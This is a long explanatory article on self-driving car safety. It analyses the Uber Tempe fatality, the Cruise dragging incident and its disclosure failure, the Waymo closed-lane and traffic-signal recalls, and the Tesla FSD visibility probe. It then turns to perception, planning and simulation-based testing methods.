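The radar detected her from about 107 metres away, which was early enough. The software predicted an object's path from its recorded positions and the usual goal of that kind of object, but it discarded the earlier positions whenever the object's label changed. With a single position it could not work out a speed, so it usually treated her as stationary. When the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the lane like other traffic. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, although a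 straight line through her successive positions would have. This kind of error arose on its own in Tempe several times in three seconds, whereas Zhang and colleagues later had to insert it into research software.

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. NTSB traces this to a design that did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber deliberately delayed hard braking because its engineers were worried about false alarms. When the system calculated that avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of braking, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, it waited one second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. It did not alert the safety driver when this delay began. If the car still couldn't avoid a crash within those limits after the delay, it would only slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less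 severe.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that this one-second wait made little difference by itself. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, with deceleration building up at no more than 5 m/s³, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. Under the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the speed would have been about 23 mph, which is far more survivable. To stop completely within the original limits, the car would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software was predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

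Volvo's own emergency braking could have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so the true number of avoided collisions may be lower.

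That left the safety driver, who was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, from 6 seconds before impact until about 1 second before. Over the whole trip, she had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. A police officer who later drove towards a stand-in for the pedestrian under the same lighting could see the stand-in from 194 metres. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn and had no dedicated safety manager. It had already caught 18 other safety drivers breaking its phone rules, yet investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this driver's videos.

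In ISO 21448's terms, a pedestrian crossing between junctions was a *known* dangerous situation. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included dummies that crossed the road in the wrong place. The engineers relied on the safety driver to make up for a gap in the software, but the company rarely checked whether drivers were watching the road. The first version of the standard came out only in 2019, but following it would have meant considering what happens when the driver looks away.

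After the crash, Uber kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for jaywalking, removed the one-second wait and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It then simulated the crash and reported that the new software would have braked more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This is weak evidence that the software would prevent other crashes, because engineers who have studied one crash for months should be able to prevent that one. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it had lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph.

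### Chains, gates and poles

Both prototypes and driverless cars have had trouble with thin or oddly shaped obstacles. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been the striking vehicle in only two crashes, and in one of those the car hit a bent bollard that leaned into the lane.

In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 driverless cars because they could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. It had counted 16 such collisions between 2022 and 2024, none of which caused injuries. By the time of the recall, the whole fleet was already running newer software. It is somewhat reassuring that the cars did little damage at low speed, but a thin chain and a cyclist's outstretched arm both return few LiDAR points, so an assessor should ask whether the fix was specific to barriers.

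An earlier recall shows why the logs matter. In May 2024 a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden telephone pole in a Phoenix alley, and the company recalled 672 vehicles the following month. Waymo said the software had assigned the pole a low damage score. More training pictures of poles might not have fixed the problem, because the error was at least partly in how the software judged the pole after detecting it.

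### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, so its safety depends partly on whether it warns the driver in time. Since 2021 Tesla has moved from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and it added software meant to detect when the camera images are no longer clear enough.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating that software in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 2026 the investigation covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed other crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle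 ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects under-reporting, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented such crashes from being identified consistently.

On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* gives the number of vehicles as 3,203,754. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reported that officials were examining whether six more crashes were linked.

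NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, appears to be the most recent official step made public. In it, NHTSA requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public, so its title is only suggestive. Tesla had until 12 August to reply or face daily fines, according to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). The agency has not announced a finding of a defect. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would require the distance driven, which NHTSA also requests in the letter.

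On the same day, NHTSA closed a case about the opposite error, unexpected braking. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard. False alarms still aren't harmless, because fear of them led Uber to hold back the brakes in Tempe.

The letter's questions would also suit a driverless car. It asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how far away it can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. A robotaxi has nobody to alert, so it must turn the answers into a speed. If it can detect a stationary obstacle at distance d, responds in time t and brakes at a, its speed v has to satisfy

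vt + v²/2a ≤ d.

A car that responds in one second and brakes at 6 m/s² can travel at up to 69 km/h and still stop within a detection range of 50 metres. If the range falls to 25 metres, the limit is 44 km/h. A car that overestimates its range in fog will drive too fast even if every detection is correct.

### Detecting the unfamiliar

An ordinary classifier cannot answer "none of these". It gives each trained class k a raw score z_k and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

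p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j).

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Scores of 12, 6 and 5 for car, cyclist and pedestrian give "car" a probability of 99.7%, and so do scores of 3, −3 and −4, although the evidence for every class is far weaker. A mattress on the road can therefore be classified as a car with high confidence. One remedy is to compute log Σ exp(z_j) from the raw scores z_j, which is about 12 in the first case and 3 in the second, and flag objects for which it is unusually low. Another is to train several networks separately and flag objects on which they disagree. This takes more computing, and networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

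Ullrich and colleagues describe such methods as a continuous check on the assumptions hidden in the training data. If the car's surroundings no longer resemble that data, the operator can narrow the conditions in which the car drives or change the method. They also report that nobody yet knows the specific effects of unfamiliar data on safety.

Research on detecting unusual road objects is much further along for camera images than for LiDAR. By 2024 the best methods scored above 90% average precision on SegmentMeIfYouCan, a public benchmark of photographs with unusual objects on or near the road. A score of 100% would mean that every pixel of an unusual object ranked as stranger than every ordinary pixel. However, the photographs were chosen because they contain something odd, whereas a robotaxi mostly drives past ordinary things. For LiDAR, Nekrasov and colleagues released STU in 2025, a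 dataset of unusual road objects with detailed 3D labels, and the existing models they adapted to it performed poorly.

That difference matters a great deal. Suppose a car meets one unfamiliar obstacle every 1,000 km. At an average of 40 km/h and ten frames a second, it processes 900,000 frames between obstacles. A detector that raises a false alarm in 0.01% of frames would produce 90 for each real obstacle. Requiring an alarm to persist for several frames would remove some of them, but a strange reflection in a puddle tends to last for several frames too.

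A method called conformal prediction can give a safety margin for position errors with guaranteed average coverage. Engineers take n detections with known true positions, sort the errors, and use the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the margin. With 999 detections and α = 0.1, that is the 900th. If that error is 0.8 metres, a margin of 0.8 metres will cover at least 90% of future errors on average, whatever network produced them, as long as future detections resemble those in the sample. This average can hide poor coverage in rare conditions. If one detection in twenty comes from fog, the margin could cover 92% of errors in clear weather and only 50% in fog and still average about 90%. Engineers can calculate a separate margin for fog, but the car then has to recognise that it is in fog, and NHTSA found Tesla's software inadequate at this.

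Developers can avoid part of the problem by having the car treat any solid object that LiDAR detects above the road surface as an obstacle, with or without a label. The car can also keep the positions it has recorded for that object. This would have helped in Tempe. It works less well for a thin chain, which returns few LiDAR points, or for a drifting plastic bag, which returns many but is safe to hit. When an unlabelled object is some distance ahead, slowing down early is usually the better response, because it gives the sensors more time and delays the passengers by a few seconds if the object turns out to be a bag.

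## Finding planning failures in unusual road situations

A car can detect everything it needs to and still do the wrong thing. The Uber car in Tempe detected the woman more than five seconds before it hit her, but its software kept predicting her path incorrectly. If planning failures include wrong predictions, they take four main forms.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | In December 2023 two Waymo cars, minutes apart, hit the same pickup in Phoenix while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle. The software had misjudged where the pickup would go. |
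| Wrong rule or priority | In 2026 Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes, partly to avoid other hazards. |
| Stopping in the wrong place | During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo cars waited for advice at dark traffic lights and held up traffic. |
| Harmful fallback | In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian and then pulled over with her underneath. |

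Some cases are easy to classify as planning failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* concerns Waymo cars that could detect a flooded lane and slow down but not necessarily stop. In April 2026, an empty car encountered impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. Better detection alone would not have fixed the problem, because the software had already detected the water.

### Telling planning from perception

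In harder cases, investigators can replay the log through the planner twice. The first run uses the object list o that the car's software produced at the time. The second uses a corrected list o*, reconstructed from all the sensor data.

| Plan from the logged list o | Plan from the corrected list o* | Likely source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Safe | Perception |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Prediction or planning |
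| Safe | Safe | Control, timing or a fault in the replay |

The replay can miss a planning failure when the perception data was also incomplete. Suppose the logged list contains "water, depth unknown" and the car drives in, while the corrected list gives a depth of 60 cm and the car stops. The table would attribute the failure to perception, but a careful driver who knew only that there was water of unknown depth would also have stopped. Investigators therefore need to ask whether the plan was reasonable given the information the software had, including what was marked as unknown.

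A replay also becomes unreliable after a second or two. If the vehicle brakes earlier under the new plan, a real driver behind it would react, but the recorded driver carries on. Investigators then need a simulation in which other road users respond to the vehicle.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Most of the public detail comes from a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and published in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The rest comes from Cruise's recall filing and the regulators' orders.

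At about 9:30 p.m., a Nissan with a human driver and a driverless Cruise car set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which steered right and braked but still hit her at about 19 mph. The Cruise car stopped, then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 mph.

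Cruise had designed its cars to stay in place after some types of collision and to pull out of traffic after others, to reach a minimal risk condition. Here the software classified the crash as a side impact and selected the pull-over response. Exponent found that a camera on the left side had her lower legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them.

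In a replay with a corrected object list, the car would probably have stayed still, so the table would list this as a perception failure. But the software had detected that the car had just hit something, and a pedestrian it had been tracking moments earlier was missing from its list. These two facts should have been enough to keep the car still.

A simple model shows how cautious the fallback needed to be. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car, D the harm from driving off in that case, and S the expected harm from staying in the lane, for example from another car running into the back. Pulling over is the better choice only if

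pD < S.

If D is a thousand times S, the car has to be more than 99.9% sure that nobody is underneath. A collision detector that relies on the apparent direction of the impact cannot provide that certainty. A human driver would get out and look, while a driverless car can stay still until remote assistance staff have checked its cameras. Those cameras may not cover the space under the car.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay put in such cases. The company estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered only about 5 million miles, so it could not have relied on road testing to reveal the problem.

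### What Cruise withheld, and what followed

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that the video Cruise showed it the next day ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video.

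Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had tried to show regulators the full video and let it "speak for itself", but that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly. Staff did not point out the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Cruise paid for the investigation, so that conclusion deserves less weight than the company's later admissions to prosecutors.

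On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing safety and misrepresentation. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned the following month. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over crash reports that left out the dragging. That November it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December.

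The incomplete disclosure also hid the planning failure, which came in the few seconds after the first stop. A summary that ended at that stop described a car that had braked for a pedestrian whom someone else had thrown in front of it, which sounds close to unavoidable. An assessor should therefore ask for the log up to the point where the car has stopped for good and staff have secured it.

### Waymo's closed lanes

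The official filings are the best source for Waymo's freeway failures in 2026, although Waymo wrote them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), last amended on 2 July, covers the spring events and 3,871 vehicles. The November filing covers the autumn events and 4,488 vehicles. The June recall covered only the fifth-generation system, whereas November's also included the sixth. Press counts differ from the filings. According to The Machine Record, an online register of AI incidents, one report put the November recalls at 3,871 vehicles, which is the June figure.

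| Date in 2026 | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software from 16 to 29 June |
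| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed with cones | Took its cars off freeways |

The June filing attributes the May entries to software that put too much weight on avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the work zone. The first cause is a planning failure and the second is a perception failure. This wording leaves it unclear how many cars made each mistake. Waymo could find out by replaying each log with the closed lane marked correctly, but the filing does not report such a test.

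Waymo does not publish how its planner weighs hazards, but a common method is to give each possible path a cost,

J = w₁(risk from other vehicles) + w₂(crossing cones) + w₃(delay),

and choose the path with the lowest total. Suppose a lorry drifts towards the car. Staying in lane costs 8 for the risk from the lorry. Moving through a gap in the cones costs 1 for that risk and 5 for crossing the cones, so the planner picks the closed lane. Raising the cone penalty to 10 would keep the car out. If the penalty is too high, though, the car might refuse to cross a cone line even to avoid a crash, or when a road worker waves it through.

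The lack of traffic in a closed lane can also lower the planner's estimate of risk once the car is inside it, and a planner that has not registered the closure may speed up. Waymo's June update addressed this by making the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. The update also improved recognition of such zones and gave them higher priority relative to other hazards. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, about a month before it reopened freeway rides to the public.

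The autumn events show that the June fix was incomplete. According to the November filing, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), the 6 November update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars drove into closed lanes. According to Rivers, the only remedy as of late November was to keep the cars off freeways. An outsider cannot tell whether the June update made such errors rarer without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period.

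Phil Koopman, a researcher in autonomous vehicle safety, had criticised Waymo for this pattern before the autumn incidents. His *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* argues that Waymo had tried a quick fix, seen more incidents and ended up with a recall three times, first with flooded roads and stopped school buses and then with the spring closures. Koopman thinks Waymo should have investigated rapidly after the first Phoenix entry on 11 April, before five more cars made the same mistake eight days later. This criticism is fair because cars with the same software are likely to repeat an error wherever they meet the same closure.

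Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events in either period, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* for the spring and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) for the autumn. Wilkins quotes a Waymo statement that calls the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". However, 24 events without a collision are too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. If each event had an independent 12% chance of a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of no collisions in 24 events. The evidence is weaker still because several cars made the same error on the same day, so the events were not fully independent.

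### Officers who change the rules

Waymo's other November recall concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before filing the recall.

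The sequence suggests a problem with memory. A stop signal still applies when a bus passes between the officer and the car, so the software has to retain the signal while the officer is out of view. Some driver-assistance cars already retain road signs this way, but a hand signal is harder because it has no fixed place or set duration. The car could drive into crossing traffic if it discards the signal too soon, or stay at the intersection after the officer has left if it retains the signal too long.

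The car must also work out who has the authority to direct it. Hogan asks in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* what a robotaxi should do if someone who is not a police officer waves it through a red light. Obeying everyone would let any passer-by control the car, but if it obeyed only people in police uniform, it would ignore road workers directing traffic.

The traffic break on Interstate 280 on 6 November shows the same weakness at freeway speed. In a traffic break, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past before the police blocked it. It might have detected every police car correctly and still treated them as slow vehicles to overtake. Hogan argues that most drivers who had never seen a traffic break would still stay behind the police, because driving is partly social. A developer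 can add a rule for traffic breaks, but that rule will not cover other improvised instructions.

### California's bar on freeway driving

The DMV's restriction took effect on 11 November, two days after the last three entries. It applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), so Waymo cannot continue driverless freeway tests in the state, even without passengers. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV found a continuing hazard despite the company's corrective actions.

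The DMV cited three cars that entered a closure on US 101. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates those entries to 5 November, so they were probably separate from the three entries on 9 November. Waymo told Paoletto that nobody was hurt on US 101 and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving.

The restriction was much narrower than the one on Cruise, which lost permission for all driverless operation. Waymo could keep serving ordinary streets, where most of its trips take place. A narrow restriction makes sense for a failure tied to one type of road, but surface streets also have cones, police officers and unexpected closures, and lower speeds there make errors less dangerous but not less likely.

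### Many cars asking for help at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo cars stopped at intersections and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service that evening.

A few days later, Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote assistance staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but requests spiked, and some cars waited in traffic while staff worked through the backlog. No sensor had failed, and the cars were following the right traffic rule. Asking for confirmation was a sensible precaution for a single car at a broken light, but it worked badly when hundreds of lights failed together.

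Such a backlog can build quickly. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time. Suppose each took 30 seconds per request, so that together they could handle 140 a minute. At 100 requests a minute, hardly any car would wait. If an outage raised demand to 200 a minute for ten minutes, 600 requests would pile up, and the last car in the queue would wait more than four minutes. Every car that blocked an intersection in the meantime could cause others to ask for help too. The response time and request rates are invented, but they show that average staffing figures are of little use for judging how well a company could handle a citywide emergency.

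Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This reduces the load on staff but also removes a human check. An assessor should ask how often staff had rejected a car's plan at a dark signal. If they almost never did, the check was not worth the staff time it took.

Remote staff also make mistakes. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus's signals were active. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the assistant wrongly answered no and the car drove past the bus. The closed-lane cases show another limit, because a car that does not recognise a closure will not request help with it. Waymo's June remedy therefore gave staff more ability to help after a car had already entered a construction zone.

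Reliance on remote assistance varies between companies and is hard to compare. Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that its cars received assistance 2–4% of the time. A figure like this combines brief confirmations with cases where the car was stuck, so an assessor would need separate figures for each, along with the longest waits.

Baidu had a similar fleet-wide failure in Wuhan in April 2026, when a system malfunction left more than 100 robotaxis stopped in traffic (The Next Web, 2026). A safety assessment that multiplies the risk for one car by the number of cars will miss such events, because the harm comes from many cars stopping in the same district at once.

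### Do end-to-end models plan better?

End-to-end driving models learn from examples, so they might cope better with situations that nobody wrote a rule for. Researchers need closed-loop tests to find out, in which the model's actions change what it encounters next. An open-loop test only compares the planned path with a recorded one, so it can miss a small error that grows as the car drifts off course.

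The two kinds of test can give very different results. In 2024, Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator, compared a well-known model, UniAD, with a simpler one, TCP. UniAD's planned paths were less than half as far from the recorded ones as TCP's, but it completed only 16% of the routes without an infraction, while TCP completed 30%.

SimLingo, a camera-only model from 2025 that also answers questions about the scene, did much better on the same routes. The table gives the percentage of routes each model completed successfully.

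| Situation | UniAD | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 22% | 88% |
| Traffic signs and signals | 14% | 82% |
| Overtaking | 18% | 57% |
| Merging | 14% | 54% |
| Giving way | 10% | 53% |
| All routes | 16% | 67% |

SimLingo improved in every category, but it remained weakest where the car has to negotiate with other road users. The giving-way category has only about ten routes, so its score is a rough estimate. None of the routes tests whether a car obeys an officer's hand signals.

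Scores have risen further since then. In December 2025, a model called TransFuser v6 had a reported driving score of 95 out of 100 on Bench2Drive. Its developers had found that the simulator's automatic "expert", whose driving the models learn to copy, had information about vehicles hidden from the models' sensors. A model that copies this expert learns to brake for no visible reason, or to pull out when it should wait for a better view. Limiting the expert's information made its driving easier to learn from.

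The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, so a car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route still gets 50. Success rates are more useful for judging safety, because a driving score of 95 does not mean that the car drove safely on 95% of routes.

Most models train on the same kinds of situation that Bench2Drive tests. The 2026 benchmark Fail2Drive pairs familiar CARLA routes with altered versions that contain new obstacles, layouts or behaviour. Success rates fell by an average of 22.8% on the altered routes. Some models drove into objects that were clearly visible in their LiDAR data, apparently because they had learned to respond to particular obstacles but not that any occupied space is impassable. A conventional planner that treats every solid object as an obstacle would avoid this error.

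Making a model reason in words before it acts may help. In 2025 Nvidia reported that its Alpamayo-R1 model, which reasons this way, had at least a quarter fewer close encounters in closed-loop simulation than a version that produced only a path. Nvidia ran these simulations itself, and they do not show how the model would handle a closure unlike any in its training data.

End-to-end models therefore seem to have fewer planning failures in situations they have trained on, with the remaining failures occurring in situations they have not. In December 2025 Waymo described a large model trained end to end, with a separate layer that checks the paths it proposes. Waymo's cars still drove into closed lanes in 2026, so neither training on a great deal of driving nor any path check in use had prevented these failures.

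The replay test is also harder to run on a pure end-to-end model, which may have no object list to correct. Investigators can instead change one feature of the scene at a time. If a simulated car drives through the cones when a lorry is beside it but not when they remove the lorry, it probably gave too much priority to avoiding the lorry. If it drives through the cones with or without the lorry but stops when they add a large "road closed" sign, it probably failed to recognise the closure.

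## Testing before release: scenarios, simulation and formal rules

Investigators who replay a failure can look for its cause by changing the scene, for example by removing a lorry or adding a "road closed" sign. Developers can use the same method before release, running thousands of variations on situations that have not yet led to a failure. They have to decide which variations to run and how far to trust the simulated results.

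### From operating conditions to a pass mark

Testing starts with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is allowed to drive. For a robotaxi, these might be freeways, by day or night, in anything short of heavy rain. Engineers list what can happen there, such as another car cutting in, traffic stopping, a tyre lying in the lane or a crew closing an exit. Each event becomes a scenario type with parameters. For a cut-in, these include both cars' speeds, the gap between them, how long the lane change takes and whether the other driver then brakes. A simulator needs a specific value for each parameter.

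Engineers take the ranges and frequencies mostly from recorded traffic. They can't draw each parameter separately, because drivers tend to leave larger gaps at higher speeds. If engineers ignored this, they would run many tests on combinations that hardly ever occur and would misjudge how common the dangerous ones are.

Simulation usually comes first because it is cheap and can't hurt anyone. Track tests then repeat some of the runs with real brakes and sensors, and road tests with a safety driver expose the car to situations missing from the list of test scenarios. Ullrich and colleagues recommend returning to the real world gradually and correcting both the simulator and the driving system in the process. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a survey of practitioners, reports that most relied on simulation before deployment because physical testing is expensive and complex.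 In about half of the follow-up responses, practitioners warned that simulation may not fully capture real conditions such as changing light and sensor noise.

The pass mark has to allow for some crashes, because no driver could avoid a collision in every cut-in. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, includes a model of a competent and careful driver. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 7.6 m/s². If a car travelling 10 m/s slower cuts in, the model driver needs a gap of about 21 metres: 11.5 metres before braking starts and 9.5 metres while braking. An automated system should therefore avoid a crash when the gap is 25 metres, but a crash at 15 metres would not count against it.

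Waymo published a similar comparison in 2022, using a model of a driver who never looks away from the danger. In simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes, the model driver avoided 62.5% and Waymo's system avoided 75%. Waymo designed the comparison, and an average can hide crashes that the model driver avoided and the system did not. An assessor should ask for those cases first. A model driver works as a benchmark only for conflicts that develop in a few seconds. For a coned-off lane, a better pass mark is a simple rule that the car stays out unless someone directs it in or it has to enter to avoid a crash.

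### Why random tests miss rare dangers

If a car fails each random trial with probability p, it will pass 1/p trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^(1/p), which is about 37% when p is small. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) uses this kind of calculation to argue that a car with a small but unacceptable accident rate can look identical to one that never has accidents. The three worked at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems.

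Importance sampling reduces the number of trials. Engineers run dangerous combinations far more often than they occur on the road, then give each result a weight that corrects for this:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)] · C(xᵢ),

where f is how often combination x occurs on the road, g is how often it occurs in the test, and C is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one cut-in in 100,000 is very tight, and the car crashes in a tenth of those. The true crash rate is then one per million cut-ins. A million random runs would produce one crash on average, and quite possibly none. If the engineers instead make half of 1,000 runs tight, they can expect about 50 crashes. Each tight run has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.00002/1,000, which matches the true rate of one per million. Its standard error is about 14%. Random sampling would need about 53 million runs to be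 as precise.

In 2023, Feng and colleagues trained simulated traffic to create dangerous encounters and reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The method depends on knowing which situations cause crashes. Suppose the car also crashes in one ordinary cut-in per 100,000, perhaps because a reflective trailer confuses the LiDAR. The true crash rate is then 11 times the estimate, but the 500 ordinary runs have only a 0.5% chance of including such a crash, so the engineers would probably miss the error and report the estimate as precise.

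A search algorithm can look for dangers that engineers did not expect. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) describes a learning agent that receives rewards for finding critical situations, based partly on how far the gap between two cars falls below a safe distance. This is a good way to find faults, but it does not show how often they would cause a crash, because the search does not account for how common each situation is.

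### How wrong is the simulator?

If simulated traffic is easier to handle than real traffic, a car can pass tests that it would fail on the road. Flaws in the simulator can also cause failures that would never happen on the road, and engineers can spend weeks fixing them. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls these problems false confidence and false alarms, and reviews 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the difference between simulation and reality.

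In 107 of the studies, researchers compared sensor data or perception, for instance by checking whether a detector does equally well on real and simulated images. In 96 they compared driving behaviour, such as the path the car took. Only 34 included safety outcomes, and only three covered sensors, behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together. Good results at one level may not hold at another. For example, a more realistic image may not change how the car drives, while a small timing error can change the test result when the car is close to the braking threshold.

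Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for paired tests, in which the same system drives the same scenarios in simulation and physically. An invented example with 200 pairs shows why the full table of results matters:

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in simulation** | 180 | 6 |
| **Fails in simulation** | 10 | 4 |

The simulator missed six of the ten real failures, even though the verdicts agree in 92% of cases. A developer who quotes only the agreement rate leaves out the most important number, which is how many real failures went undetected. Outsiders can rarely work this out, since 80% of the studies came with no public code, data or other test material.

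*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared simulated and real driving, using a small vehicle with a camera and LiDAR and a digital copy of it. One modular and one end-to-end driving system drove indoor courses in four set-ups: pure simulation, a real vehicle in a virtual environment, a mixture of real and virtual surroundings, and fully real tests. The first two simplified critical aspects of sensing and vehicle movement. The mixed set-up made perception more realistic without making the tests less safe. These results help in choosing a set-up, but tests of a small vehicle indoors can't show how well a simulator predicts a full-size car's braking on a wet freeway.

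Developers try to close the gap with learned simulators, which build scenes from recorded drives. AlpaSim, for example, turns driving logs into 3D scenes. At each step, according to *OpenLongTail* (2026), it generates the camera images the car would see from its current position, so a steering error changes the next image. The images can look very realistic, but *Argus* (2026) reports that they are faithful only near the path of the original drive. AlpaSim therefore keeps the car within 4 metres of that path. In the tests *Argus* describes, scenes lasted about 20 seconds on one track of the benchmark and 5.5 seconds on the other, and other road users repeated their recorded movements. This is enough to test emergency braking, but not a pull-over across two lanes or a negotiation with another driver at a junction.

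Simulators can also use learned software to control the other road users. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) warns that such a simulator may score high on traffic realism and still be unsuitable for training a driving system, because errors in the simulated traffic can reward a car for not stopping at intersections. The same errors would also distort test results.

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence from outside driving. It tested robot-control software both in a learned simulator and on real robots, from 20 starting positions for each of four tasks. The scores correlated strongly but were slightly higher in the simulator. A simulator like that is good for choosing the better of two software versions, but riskier for deciding whether either version passes, because its scores tend to be too high.

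A deeper objection, from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, is that a simulator may accurately predict the accident rate of one version of the car's software but fail for the next. Suppose an update makes the car hesitate oddly once in 100 million cases, and real drivers misread the hesitation and crash. The simulated drivers may not react at all, because developers have checked their behaviour only against the old version. A simulator therefore cannot be certified permanently, but developers can run new paired tests wherever an update changes how the car drives.

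### A following distance with a proof

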